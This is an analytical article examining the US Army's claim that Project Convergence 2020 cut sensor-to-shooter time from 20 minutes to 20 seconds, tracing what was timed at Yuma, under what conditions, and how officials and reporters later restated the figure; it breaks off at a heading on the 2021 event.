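# The US Army's claim that Project Convergence cut targeting time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds

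## The kill chain and the Army's first statement of the claim

In September 2020 the United States Army said that experiments in the Arizona desert had cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. The experiments were part of Project Convergence, a series of trials in which the Army links sensors, software and weapons. Taken at face value, that is a sixtyfold gain in speed. Nearly all of it would have to come from moving information faster, because a gun crew and a shell in flight take about as long as before.

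The claim drew attention well beyond the specialist press. Fox News reported that the Army was trying to bring "warfare at speed" to future combat. Spoehr (2020) warned in *Project Convergence*, a commentary for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, that the project's success could lead the Army astray, but agreed that "immediately responsive targeting systems will be essential" in future wars.

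### How a kill chain works

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) gives the Army's short version, "locating and firing on targets". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how one Army corps adopted targeting software, lists more steps. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign them to firing units, and fire. Analysts then examine the damage. Sensor-to-shooter time runs from a sensor's detection of a target to a weapon's response, though people who quote such times disagree on when to start and stop timing.

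In an artillery mission, for example, a forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for gun crews who cannot see them, sits on a ridge and detects vehicles moving in the valley below. Through a thermal sight, the observer identifies them as enemy armour, and then locates them by reading off their map grid coordinates. The observer next sends a call for fire, a short message in a fixed format that gives the target's position and describes it.

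The message goes to a fire support element, the staff cell that coordinates artillery, mortars and aircraft for a commander. Its members choose a battery that is in range, has suitable shells and is not busy with something more urgent. They check that no friendly troops are close to the point of impact and that no friendly aircraft will cross the shell's path, a step called clearing fires. Someone with the necessary authority approves the strike.

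The mission then passes to a fire direction center. The observed-fire manual hosted by the U.S. Marine Corps calls the observer the "eyes" of the system and this center its "brain". The center's staff convert the target's position into settings for the guns and send them to the crews as fire commands. The crews load, aim and fire. The shell can take from a few seconds to more than a minute to arrive, depending on the range. The observer then reports where it landed and either corrects the aim for another round or assesses the damage.

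### Where the minutes go

Little of the delay comes from the gun. In principle, the Army could already pass such a mission from observer to howitzer by computer. James Nemec and Thomas Caldwell, two officers writing in the FA Journal (2021), describe the intended process. The observer takes a grid from a digital map and sends it as text. Computers at each headquarters along the way then check the request against the rules for coordinating fires, do the gunnery calculations and deliver an order to the guns. Those computers run fire-control software called the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). *AFATDS GETS AN UPGRADE* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) describes the replacement for this software, which was then about 30 years old.

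In practice the digital link often failed. Nemec and Caldwell watched units at the National Training Center, the Army's large manoeuvre training area at Fort Irwin, California, struggle to set up reliable data connections between observers and guns. The units immediately fell back on voice radio, which requires each station to hear the coordinates, write them down, read them back and type them into its own machine. The two officers say the links failed because crews had not practised enough with the equipment, relay teams needed training in carrying data by radio, and a vehicle could count as fully ready for action while its digital sets were broken.

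Retyping also delays targeting when data passes from one service's systems to another's. Lewellen, Patrick and Jennings (2019) explain in *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* that Army and Air Force systems used different message formats, so soldiers and airmen had to watch "a multitude of internet relay chat windows" and copy the data across by hand, which took time and risked mistakes. In April 2019 their team tried software that translated the messages automatically. An Air Force control center in California sent a call for fire to an artillery headquarters at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and the machine-to-machine transfer took "only" minutes. The Army counted that as a success, seventeen months before it began to claim 20 seconds for a whole chain. The work also showed that units could clear air and ground space for a strike faster if they had a better shared view of where everyone was.

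Project Convergence had a small version of the same problem. *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'*, an article on the defence news site Breaking Defense, reports that the terminal relaying satellite data used eight-digit grid coordinates while AFATDS used ten-digit ones. A soldier explained that until a software patch arrived, "the operator has to go in there and add a zero". Eight digits fix a point to within ten metres and ten digits to within one, so the extra zero made the coordinates fit the required format without making the location more precise.

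Clearance and approval, by contrast, take time because they depend on other people. A staff officer asks a neighbouring unit or an airspace manager whether the way is clear, and waits for an answer. Gen. John M. "Mike" Murray singled out this step in a Defense News interview published in Army Times' *Inside Project Convergence* (2020), saying that at the National Training Center "it takes a while to clear fires". Murray commanded Army Futures Command, the organisation behind Project Convergence. FIRESTORM, software that the Army tried out in Arizona, addresses this part of the chain by checking the airspace and recommending which weapon should engage a reported target.

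Estimates of how long the whole traditional process takes vary. Murray and Hagner (2021), in *Project Convergence*, put a call for fire at 10 to 20 minutes. In a discussion also titled *Project Convergence* at CSIS, another Washington think tank, an Army official said the average at the National Training Center was about 14 minutes.

### Project Convergence in 2020

Army Futures Command leads the Army's modernisation. By 2019 it had 34 high-priority programmes in development, including long-range guns, aircraft, armoured vehicles and radio networks, and the Army had realised it needed to find out early whether they would work together. It set up Project Convergence to do this. *Campaign of learning* (Reinier, 2020), the command's own announcement, describes experiments as often as every two weeks throughout the year, leading up to an annual main event at Yuma Proving Ground, a test range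 in Arizona.

The first main event ran from 11 August to 18 September 2020, and the Army set aside 21 and 23 September for demonstrations to senior leaders. *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives 1 September as the closing date. But Reinier's announcement described the event as still under way on 10 September, so the Army's date of 18 September is better.

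About 500 people took part, but Murray told Defense News that most of them were data collectors. He said the exercise represented an operation by a platoon (a few dozen soldiers) and would link "less than a handful" of sensors and weapons. According to a spokeswoman for the command cited in *Project Convergence 2020* (Roque, 2020), the plan involved two sensors, two shooters and two targets. A test of that size provides little evidence of how the same software would handle simultaneous requests from a whole division.

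### Murray's statement of 10 September

Murray presented the project to the public on 10 September 2020 at CNAS's *Virtual Fireside Chat with General John M. Murray* (2020), an online event held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that the Army would need to strike targets faster than it had in its recent wars. Against an enemy like Iraq, he said, "it was probably okay to take tens of minutes" between identifying a target and hitting it, but it would not be against Russia or China. Lacdan (2020) covered the talk for the Army's news service in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, and reported that Murray described a future battle as "hyperactive", widely dispersed and exceptionally lethal.

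Willie Nelson, who led the command's work on space, gave Breaking Defense a more concrete reason. Russian and Chinese artillery units fire a few rounds and drive away, because an opponent's radar can trace the shells back to the gun. If a battery stays in place for only a few minutes, a 20-minute kill chain is too slow to hit it.

Murray then described the chain his teams were building. Satellites in low orbit, Gray Eagle drones and ground sensors would supply the data. A command post at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, in Washington State, would process it with experimental software and send targeting data back to Yuma, where a howitzer, a drone or a ground vehicle would fire. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* quotes him on the time from satellite to shots fired: "right now, we have some success doing that in less than 20 seconds."

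This cautious wording means only that the chain had worked that fast at least some of the time. It leaves open how many attempts the teams had made, how many had failed and how long a typical run took. The headline above it makes a stronger claim, since a gun that fires within 20 seconds has not yet hit its target. The comparison is also mismatched, because Murray's "tens of minutes" ended with a round on the target, while the 20 seconds, in Breaking Defense's account, ended when the artillery opened fire.

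He also did not give 20 minutes as the older time in either report of the talk. "Tens of minutes" is looser and could as easily mean 40. The command's written announcement of the same day does not include a 20-second figure. In it, Murray's deputy, Lt. Gen. Jim Richardson, spoke of making decisions "in minutes in places where it used to take days".

### A goal and a result

Lacdan heard the same talk but reported under 20 seconds as a target. In his account, the teams would attempt it at the demonstrations on 21 and 23 September, and the satellite-to-howitzer demonstration had to achieve it to count as a success. The two reports are compatible because Murray was speaking eleven days before the first demonstration. Any "success" he had in mind came from earlier runs that visiting reporters had not seen, and the demonstrations were a chance to repeat it before an audience.

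His interview with Defense News, given during the event, suggests the same thing. He said FIRESTORM had already shown "great success" and could put fire on a target at least ten times faster than current practice, "but we still have a ways to go". Ten times faster than 20 minutes is two minutes. "At least" allows for a larger gain, but the claim is much more modest than the sixtyfold improvement needed to reach 20 seconds.

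Roque (2020) watched the second demonstration for Janes, a defence publisher. Roque's report of 25 September described cutting the "decision-making cycle" from 20 minutes to 20 seconds as "one of the ultimate goals of the effort". That cycle is narrower than the whole chain from detection to impact. Roque found the rapid events hard to follow at times and wrote that the goal was "seemingly achieved". Three days later the Congressional Research Service was equally guarded, writing that the whole experiment was "supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds".

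The Army set this number as a target and, within the same few weeks, reported it as a result. That isn't improper, since engineers usually work towards a stated target. But a team that knows the target in advance can tune a short, familiar sequence until it passes, and the recorded time is then closer to the best the system can do than to what a commander could expect on an ordinary day.

"These are very immature technologies that we're piecing together to understand potential," Murray said at the CNAS event. He added that Yuma had almost no "programs of record", the Pentagon's term for projects with an established place in its budget. People were "recoding software every night to fix problems", so the system behind a fast run one day was not quite the one soldiers had used the day before. Murray called this recoding part of the magic and expected future commanders to have young programmers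 doing the same in their command posts. He also expected a real enemy to attack the links that the system relied on. In a contested environment, he said, "we just won't have wide open pipes to push data through".

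## What was timed at Yuma in September 2020, and under what conditions

The Army showed its kill chain to visitors at Yuma on Monday 21 and Wednesday 23 September 2020. Koester (2020), in *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*, reported more than 100 senior Army leaders in the audience. Reporters came on the Wednesday and watched from a small warehouse. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) describes eight large screens at the front, four showing live video from the range and four showing the software at work. Ten operators sat beneath them and ran the battle. In the scenario, according to The Washington Times (2020), an unnamed country had invaded its neighbour and set up air defences, long-range weapons and command posts, which the Army had to find and destroy.

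### From satellite image to cannon shot

Murray had linked the 20 seconds to a satellite finding a target for a howitzer, and the scenario opened with an engagement of that kind. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range. The Army does not own such satellites, and people still had to task them, or tell them where to look. Willie Nelson told Breaking Defense that his teams could request information about an area and get it very quickly, but that tasking involved "human intervention". The Army started timing once a sensor had collected data, so it did not count the time spent on tasking.

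The satellites sent their images to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The Army was developing a station called TITAN for this job, but it was not ready, so the teams used a stand-in called ADV. Breaking Defense's *‘Improvised Mode’* (2020) describes ADV as a prototype for some of TITAN's main technologies.

Prometheus, an experimental AI system, ran alongside the station. It combined the incoming data and picked out likely targets, work that Nelson said would otherwise take analysts in the United States many hours. In a test in Germany earlier that year, it had supplied targets to towed howitzers and rocket launchers. C4ISRNET reported that an Army official at Yuma said the system's accuracy was still improving, and that in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. That would take longer than 20 seconds unless the drone was already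 near the target. C4ISRNET does not say whether the Army timed those engagements.

An operator at the ground station then sent the target data 1,300 miles to Yuma, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*. The target appeared there on the Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map that showed all its users the same friendly and enemy positions.

FIRESTORM worked inside this shared map. For each new target, it recommended one of the available weapons based on the terrain, the distances and the number of other threats. It also kept two crews from firing at the same target, so operators didn't have to coordinate this by telephone. In this engagement it recommended the Extended Range Cannon Artillery (ERCA), a prototype self-propelled howitzer with a very long barrel. The operators approved the recommendation, the order went out, and the cannon fired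 at a target 40 km away.

Developers in New Jersey had worked on the FIRESTORM software for only a couple of years, and Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, first learned of it in July 2019. Murray and Hagner say the weeks at Yuma raised it from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 3 roughly corresponds to a laboratory proof of concept, and level 6 to a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

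The Army kept a person in the chain to approve each strike. "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target," Coffman told reporters. FIRESTORM's recommendations often appeared almost instantly, and operators could accept them with a few clicks. If the whole sequence took 20 seconds, including the transmission from orbit and Prometheus's analysis, the approver had only part of that time to judge whether the software was right. This was less of a problem at Yuma than it would be in a war. The organisers had placed the targets on a closed range, so nobody had to check whether a suspected missile launcher was really a civilian lorry, or whether a neighbouring unit had moved in beside it.

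### Where the timing started and stopped

Press accounts from 2020 mostly agree on the number but differ on what it measured. C4ISRNET defined it most precisely, as the time from when a sensor collects data to when a weapon is ordered to engage. Breaking Defense, reporting Murray's earlier talk, counted until the artillery opens fire. Roque and Aviation Week both wrote of a "decision" cycle, which suggests the timing ended when somebody chose to strike. Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020* applied the comparison to an even smaller step, FIRESTORM's matching of a weapon to a target.

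Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, described one run from the Monday. A satellite spotted an object, the software classed it as an air defence weapon and recommended a howitzer, a commander decided to strike, and the crew fired. The whole process took less than a minute.

| Account | Start event | Stop event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | Sensor collects data | Weapon ordered to engage | 20 seconds |
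| Breaking Defense | Satellite or drone detects target | Artillery opens fire | Under 20 seconds |
| Roque | Not given | End of decision-making cycle | 20 seconds |
| Aviation Week | Not given | End of decision cycle | 20 seconds |
| Fox News | Not given | FIRESTORM picks a weapon | "Seconds" |
| Stars and Stripes | Satellite spots target | Howitzer fires | Under one minute |

Most of these accounts can be true together. If the order reached the crew after 20 seconds and the crew took another half-minute to fire, C4ISRNET's definition would be consistent with the run Stars and Stripes reported. Breaking Defense's version would then be too generous, at least for that run. Coffman's description also suggests that the clock stopped before the gun fired. He said the compelling part of the project was "everything that happens before the lanyard is pulled", referring to the cord that fires a gun.

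The start event is less certain than C4ISRNET's definition suggests. The same article times the 40 km shot from the identification of the target, after the satellite has sent down its images and Prometheus has searched them. C4ISRNET says those earlier steps also took "just seconds" but gives no separate time for them.

### The shell's flight

The 20 seconds cannot have ended when the shell landed, because a shell would have to average 2 km per second to cover 40 km in that time.

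Modern artillery shells leave the gun at about half that speed. The European manufacturer KNDS's *Ammunition Catalogue 2026-2027* lists a 155 mm shell with a maximum range of 40 km and an initial speed of 946 metres per second. Even in a straight line at that speed, the shell would take 42 seconds to travel 40 km. Its actual flight takes considerably longer because it follows an arc and air resistance slows it.

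The ERCA fired shells at a higher speed than an ordinary howitzer. Its barrel was 49 per cent longer, which gave the expanding gas more time to push the shell, as Breaking Defense explained after an earlier test. At Yuma the Army also used the XM1113, a shell with its own rocket motor. The maker's data sheet, GD-OTS's *155MM XM1113* (2022), gives a range of 40 km from a standard barrel and more than 60 km from one of the ERCA's length.

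Neither source gives a muzzle velocity for the ERCA. Henderson (2021), in *Army team blasts to record velocities from an Extended Range Cannon Artillery*, reported a record velocity for the programme the following year but did not give the figure. The exact speed would not change the result, because the gun and the rocket together would have to more than double the speed of the KNDS shell. A shell that could average 2 km per second over 40 km would also fly far beyond the ERCA's advertised range of just over 70 km.

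C4ISRNET's account of the day, in which identifying the target and sending the orders took less time than the projectile took to arrive, fits this calculation.

Adding a 42-second flight to the 20 seconds gives about a minute from detection to impact, without allowing for loading, aiming or air resistance. In the CSIS discussion, the Army's 14-minute average for the traditional process ran until rounds landed on the target. If the 20-minute baseline also ended at impact, the gain at this range would be about twentyfold at best, a third of the sixtyfold gain from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

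### The network

Army officials said the 20-second time depended on the quality of the network and on the number of "hops", or relays, between the sensor and the data's destination, according to C4ISRNET. Each relay has to receive the data and pass it on, and may have to resend some of it over a poor link.

After the images reached Washington State, the main link to Yuma, where the howitzer was, ran through a communications satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. A radio signal travels up and back down in about a quarter of a second, so the distance added little delay. Most of the difficulty was in getting the equipment at each end to work together.

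Much of the network came from a package of radios that the Army had designed to connect ground troops within an infantry brigade. "We're pushing them to limits that we never envisioned," Maj. Gen. Peter Gallagher, who led the Army's network modernisation, told Breaking Defense. A specialised signal battalion provided the satellite link, using equipment that most Army units did not have.

The teams had connected many of these systems in a hangar in June. Breaking Defense's *Network, GPS Will Be Jammed In Project Convergence 2021* reports that they then spent six weeks in the desert getting the network to work. Murray told C4ISRNET that links among ground units and among aircraft worked well, but that connecting the ground to the air was hard. The teams used a chain of small drones to relay the signal between them. Crosswinds grounded aircraft on many days. *Army to build on results from first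 Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020) quotes Coffman as saying the network was "not going to be sufficient to scale".

Gallagher said electronic warfare, such as the jamming of radio links, was "not part of the Project Convergence 2020 scenario" because in many cases the teams were connecting the technologies for the first time. Nelson said they did some testing without satellite navigation but left most of that, and all the jamming, to later exercises. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in October that the approach depends on "unfettered access to the electromagnetic spectrum". If the time varies with network quality, as the officials said, the 20-second result applies to an undisrupted network.

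### Targets, weapons and rehearsal

The targets were mock-ups of tanks, air defence systems and other enemy equipment. The Army was firing live ammunition, so it used no live opposing force. The mock-ups did not react to the attack, whereas a real missile crew might camouflage its launcher, set out decoys or drive away before the shell lands.

The Army also had few weapons to fire at the targets. The ERCA long-range cannon at Yuma was the only one in existence. Alongside it were a few Gray Eagle drones, a swarm of smaller ones, and some trucks standing in for future combat vehicles. Most ground weapons can't reach 40 km, so FIRESTORM's choice of the cannon was easy. A division in combat might have to assign many targets at once to dozens of guns, several of them busy or short of ammunition.

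Programmers worked on the software throughout. "We had all kinds of problems," Murray told C4ISRNET, and Coffman described coders sitting next to operators and "iterating and iterating until we got what we wanted". Schauer (2020), in *The most important thing the Army is doing*, presents this as a strength of the event, and it was one for development. The Washington Times reports that the coders could change FIRESTORM freely because the government owned it. This constant revision also means that by late September the programmers had tuned the system to the range and network used at Yuma.

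The demonstrations can fairly be called scripted in a limited sense. The Army had planned the satellite-to-howitzer engagement and its 20-second limit, and Lacdan reported both ten days before the first visitor day. Roque wrote that the Army ran its scenarios over several hours to demonstrate specific "threads", or set sequences linking a sensor to a weapon. The organisers therefore knew in advance which sensors would be used, roughly what they would detect, and which weapons would be available.

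The event was still a real test. Nelson said the teams were passing "real data" and firing real ordnance. *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army* (Schauer, 2020) reports that the proving ground ran the event as a test and tracked the new rocket-assisted shells with five radars instead of the usual one. Some of the shots also failed in front of the Army's most senior leaders.

### The two misses

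C4ISRNET counted two missed targets on 23 September. In one case, a Gray Eagle drone found a target and ordered a second Gray Eagle to drop a glide bomb on it. The first drone was supposed to guide the bomb over the Army's tactical network, without satellite navigation or a laser to mark the target. It lost its network connection, and the bomb missed.

In the other failure, an XM1113 shell fired from the ERCA landed beside its target but did not explode. "It was accurate, but it didn't go off every time," said Brig. Gen. John Rafferty, who was in charge of modernising the Army's long-range weapons. Before Yuma, the Army had fired this shell only with an inert filling, never with high explosive. C4ISRNET does not report which engagement produced the dud, so it may or may not have been the 40 km shot.

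Roque reported that the officials watching grew more tense as shots went wrong, and began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. It was for the glide bomb, but the shell had a problem with its explosive that a faster or more reliable network would not have fixed.

Coffman responded to the misses by saying that the Army had not come to Yuma for "a precision fires exercise", but to speed up the flow of information from the sensor to the weapon. That is a reasonable reply about the dud, because the information had reached the gun and the shell had reached the right place. It works less well for the glide bomb, which still needed information from the network after the drones had picked the target and released the bomb. The network failed to deliver that information, but a timing that stopped at the order would still have recorded a success.

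### How many runs

The Army's 2020 articles and the press reports do not give the number of timed runs, how many took under 20 seconds, or the average time. The closest to a range is the "10-20 seconds" that Breaking Defense attributed to Murray during the exercise. Fox News reported that developers claimed a time as low as 20 seconds only "in some cases". A year later, Murray and Hagner, who had access to the command's data, called the event a proof of concept and gave only an upper limit, "less than 30 seconds", without the number of runs.

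Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy came closest to saying how many runs there had been. He said that AI systems need hundreds or thousands of repetitions to become reliable, and told reporters that they "might have seen the fourth rep". He was speaking loosely, but four runs would be far too few to show how long the targeting chain usually takes or how often it fails.

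## How officials and reporters repeated and changed the figure, 2020 to 2024

### What officials said, 2020 to 2022

Murray's "less than 20 seconds" on 10 September 2020 was more exact than most of what officials later said under their own names. At Yuma, Coffman said that when software matches each target with the best weapon, "you go from tens of minutes to tens of seconds". That wording fits many results, including a drop from 20 minutes to 50 seconds, which would be only a 24-fold gain. It could also describe the Monday howitzer run, which took less than a minute.

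Dickstein (2020) quoted the remark in the Stars and Stripes article *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster*, but wrote that the Army "intends" to make the cut. Gen. Joseph Martin, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the software could one day let an Army commander launch an attack from a Navy destroyer or a Marine fighter jet in less than 30 seconds. He called what he had seen "prototype technology" and said it was not yet mature enough for the Army to start a programme. Dickstein wrote that soldiers at the Army's main training centres might not use anything like it for a decade.

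Koester quotes Brig. Gen. Walter Rugen, who directed the Army's work on new helicopters and drones, as saying that linking the Army's new systems was going to "refine our kill chains down to seconds". Rugen did not say how many seconds, or how long the process had taken before. He too was describing what the technology would do eventually.

Some early press reports covered only part of the targeting chain. Defense Daily's *Army Sees Success At Project Convergence With Future Tech Pushing Target Data*, for example, described a capacity for "passing targeting data in a matter of seconds". On 25 September, C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* compared 20 seconds with 20 minutes. It attributed the comparison to unnamed Army officials and included their condition that the time depended on the network.

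On 15 June 2021, Murray gave a Senate subcommittee an approximate version of the figure. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had asked what the Army learned at Yuma and whether anything had gone wrong. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Army Modernization in Review of the Defense Authorization Request* (2021), Murray answered that a process had gone from "tens of minutes, down to tens of seconds", including with sensors in space. He used Coffman's phrase instead of his own "less than 20 seconds". He also left out the qualifier "some success" and did not tell the senators how often the process had been that fast.

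Murray also told Kelly that "nothing worked perfectly" at the event and that it was "not a canned exercise". When Kelly asked whether the weapon-matching algorithm amounted to artificial intelligence, Murray replied, "I would say machine learning at this point".

The Army's written statement for the same hearing, *Fiscal Year 2022 Army Modernization Program* (Bush, Murray and Peterson, 2021), described Project Convergence as a campaign of learning and gave no kill-chain time in that passage. It did report that the Army had cut the average time to approve a requirements document from 245 days to 119.

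Richardson, who had been Murray's deputy in 2020, made a still more modest claim in October 2022. In *Project Convergence*, an article for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, he wrote that the Army had cut sensor-to-shooter time from minutes to seconds "in other cases", without saying which (Richardson, 2022). He called the 2020 experiment "rudimentary and ground-centric" and added that it "did not even reflect how we fight now" because it left out the other services.

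### Kris Osborn's articles

The figure lost most of its qualifiers over a series of articles by the defence journalist Kris Osborn. Osborn was at Yuma in 2020 and wrote about it for Fox News at the end of that September. That article still attributed the claim to senior developers, who said the Army had cut the process from "as much as 20 minutes" to "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". In this wording, 20 minutes is the slow end of the old range and 20 seconds is the fast end of the new one.

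The same article shows why "in some cases" mattered. Operators in Washington State found a rocket launcher at Yuma and alerted a helicopter crew, who used a small drone to look for it. The ERCA then fired a guided shell 56 km to destroy the launcher. Osborn wrote that this happened "quickly" but did not say how long it took. Flying a drone out to search for a target would normally take longer than 20 seconds.

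Osborn's later articles are undated, but their contents suggest a rough order. The National Interest's *Army Makes Breakthrough in ‘Sensor-to-Shooter’ Time for Project Convergence 21* dates from 2021, before that year's event. It does not mention 20 minutes or 20 seconds, but Osborn wrote that finding targets and attacking them was "all now happening in a matter of seconds", which extends the claim to the attack itself. Murray is more cautious in the same article, saying "Not everything worked".

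In 2022, The National Interest's *The Army's Project Convergence Takes War to the Speed of Light* repeated the figure, stating that the process used to take "as long as twenty minutes" and "is now being done in twenty seconds". Osborn kept the qualifier on the old time but dropped both qualifiers on the new one and no longer attributed it to the developers who had supplied it. The present tense also makes an experimental result sound like routine practice in Army units.

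A companion piece in The National Interest from the same year, *The Army's Project Convergence Takes Targeting to the Speed of Light*, gives a better account of what was timed, limiting the 20 seconds to identifying a target and choosing a weapon. Osborn placed the result at Yuma in 2020, but also wrote that the Army had achieved it "through a range of replicated combat scenarios", which suggests repeated success in varied conditions. Lacdan had reported a plan for two sensors, two shooters and two targets.

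Osborn published the last version after 2022 on Warrior Maven, a website he runs. He wrote that AI-enabled systems shorten the process "from 20 minutes down to 20 seconds", without qualifying either number. He also wrote that forces find and destroy targets "in seconds of milliseconds", which is too fast for any artillery shell.

None of these later articles reports a new timing to justify the stronger wording. The figure's appearances on Fox News, The National Interest and Warrior Maven all come from Osborn, so they are not three separate confirmations. The Army also read this coverage. Richardson's 2022 article cites a 2020 National Interest piece by Osborn as a reference for FIRESTORM.

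### "Supposedly"

Andrew Feickert was more careful in the Congressional Research Service's briefing on the project, writing in September 2020 that the experiment was "supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds". A year later, the Congressional Research Service (2021) changed "experiment" to "sequence" but kept "supposedly". It used the same sentence in the sixth version of the briefing, in June 2022.

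Feickert did not explain why he wrote "supposedly". His account of the sequence closely follows Murray's talk of 10 September, including the choice of a howitzer, a Gray Eagle or a ground vehicle to fire. The Congressional Research Service also took its illustration of the exercise from an Army briefing that day. His sentence is therefore probably based on what the Army said before visitors had seen a demonstration. He probably used "supposedly" because he had not been able to check the claim, and the word isn't evidence that the Army missed its time.

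His hedge also applies to a very broad version of the claim, in which the 20 seconds cover everything from when a satellite or drone detects the target to when it is engaged. He gave no older time for comparison in 2020 or 2022, so members of Congress who relied on his briefing would not have read that targeting had become sixty times faster.

### The 20-minute baseline

The accounts that quote 20 minutes do not say who measured it, which units were timed, or how many fire missions were included. C4ISRNET described both times as running from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage. The comparison would be fair if somebody had timed the old process that way, but the officials offered no such measurement.

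In his talk, Murray tied his "tens of minutes" to Desert Storm and Operation Iraqi Freedom, the wars of 1991 and 2003, according to Lacdan's *U.S. Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. The 20-minute figure may therefore have started as a general's rough recollection of wars 29 and 17 years earlier.

The range Murray and Hagner gave in 2021 for a call for fire, 10 to 20 minutes, is a closer match and agrees with Osborn's "as much as 20 minutes". If the claim's 20 minutes is the top of that range, the sixtyfold gain compares the slowest old time with one of the fastest new ones. Going from Murray and Hagner's lower figure of 10 minutes to their upper limit of 30 seconds would be a twentyfold gain.

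### Richardson's 14 minutes

Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, gave a different baseline at the CSIS discussion of Project Convergence. Defense Daily's *Army Details Project Convergence Data Informing Progress* places the discussion on a Wednesday. Thompson (2022), in *Army’s Project Convergence emphasizes importance of synced technologies*, called it recent on Tuesday 22 February 2022, so it took place no later than 16 February and probably not long before that.

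Richardson described a soldier at the National Training Center watching troops who play the enemy come down a valley. He said it takes about 14 minutes on average to put rounds on a target after seeing it. After the 2021 event, he said, "we got that down to seconds", but he did not say how many. He credited the improvement to 2021, although Murray had told the Senate that the Army achieved it in 2020.

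The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Going from 20 minutes to 20 seconds is the sixtyfold gain, but going from Richardson's 14 minutes to 20 seconds is a 42-fold gain. Richardson's 14 minutes also ended when the rounds landed, so a like-for-like comparison has to add flight time to the 20 seconds. A shell takes at least 42 seconds to fly 40 km, which brings the new time to at least 62 seconds and reduces the gain to less than 14-fold.

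Even if both timings ended at the same event, the comparison would not show how much of the gain came from the technology. Soldiers at the training centre face a moving enemy, data links that often fail and guns that may already be busy. The average there also includes tired and poorly practised crews. At Yuma, engineers spent weeks preparing a short sequence against mock-ups on a closed range, and rewrote the software when it failed.

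The difference between 14 minutes and 20 seconds reflects an easier task, expert help and rehearsal as well as the software. Crews using the old equipment would presumably also have beaten 14 minutes if they had practised one engagement on a closed range for six weeks. To measure the software's effect alone, the Army would have to run the same crews against the same targets many times, with and without the software, and time every run the same way.

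The two timings also started at different points. Richardson's began when a soldier saw the enemy, while the Yuma timing began after a satellite was already overhead and had collected its data. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis of the 2021 event, told the CSIS audience that his colleagues had been improving the part of the chain from the satellite to the weapon but "kind of forgetting" how hard it is to get a satellite to the right place and keep it there.

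Some of the gain must still come from the technology. Murray told the Senate that software at Joint Base Lewis-McChord fixed the target's position to ten digits, cleared the fires, put the result into a standard message format and sent it to Yuma. People otherwise do much of this by radio and keyboard, which is far slower. The time saved is least certain for clearing fires, because an empty test range has little to clear. In its report on the 2022 event, Air & Space Forces Magazine asked what use faster targeting would be if it then took hours to clear the airspace.

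Armies can also speed up targeting without an advanced network. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports that some Russian artillery crews in Ukraine could target a position within three minutes of spotting it, thanks to reconnaissance drones and other tools. Twenty seconds is nine times faster than that. Those crews were among the faster ones in an army with two years of combat experience, so their time isn't typical either. Still, it suggests that drones and practice could remove much of the 14 minutes without FIRESTORM.

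### "Two orders of magnitude"

In March 2024, Alex Miller, science and technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, told reporters at that year's Project Convergence in California that the Army was seeing a "two orders of magnitude" increase, or about a hundredfold, in the speed at which data reached weapons crews since the first event. This was a larger improvement than the sixtyfold one implied by going from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but it covered only the delivery of data to crews, not the whole targeting process.

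Miller was talking about passing data, one step in the chain, which can become a hundred times faster while the other steps take as long as before. The hundredfold speedup cannot be a further improvement on the 20 seconds, because that would leave a fifth of a second, too short for anyone to read a recommendation and approve a strike. Miller also said that, in certain cases, processes that had taken minutes took seconds. Defense One's headline left out that limit and applied the change to "targeting time".

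Miller also attributed part of the gain to simpler procedures. "A lot of it was just making sure we didn't over-classify things," he said. With fewer secrecy restrictions on the data, soldiers could send it to other services and foreign partners without routing it through a person. The Army had also adopted a shared board of information and tasks, a method borrowed from software development, in place of some of the slides and dashboards it had used to share targeting data. New equipment also contributed, including the TITAN ground station, which had not been ready in 2020. Miller did not say how much of the hundredfold gain came from each change. He called the speed of American targeting competitive with that of adversaries.

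## Harder tests and outside assessments, 2020 to 2026

### Spoehr's warning

Spoehr, a retired lieutenant general, published his commentary on 16 November 2020, about eight weeks after the demonstrations at Yuma. He praised the Army for organising the event quickly and at fairly modest cost, and for openly accepting failures such as the lost connection between the two Gray Eagles. He worried more about what would come next. The Army had already promised to add a live opposing force, jamming and a new missile in 2021, and allied units in 2022.

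Spoehr argued that this kind of growth tends to spoil experiments. As an event attracts more money, participants and attention, a public failure becomes more embarrassing, and the organisers are tempted to settle the results in advance. "Experiments often become demonstrations," he wrote, and at worst they become shows that help a service win its budget. He recommended setting the questions early and admitting only the people and equipment needed to answer them.

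He did not accuse the Army of fixing the 2020 results and did not discuss the 20-second figure. But the Army had chosen both the engagement and its time limit before the visitors arrived, a practice he warned about. The misses on 23 September are evidence against a fixed result, because an Army staging the demonstration would not have planned for a bomb to miss in front of its own generals.

His remedy also has a drawback, because a small, tightly controlled event provides little evidence of how the software would perform at a larger scale.

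### Project Convergence 2021

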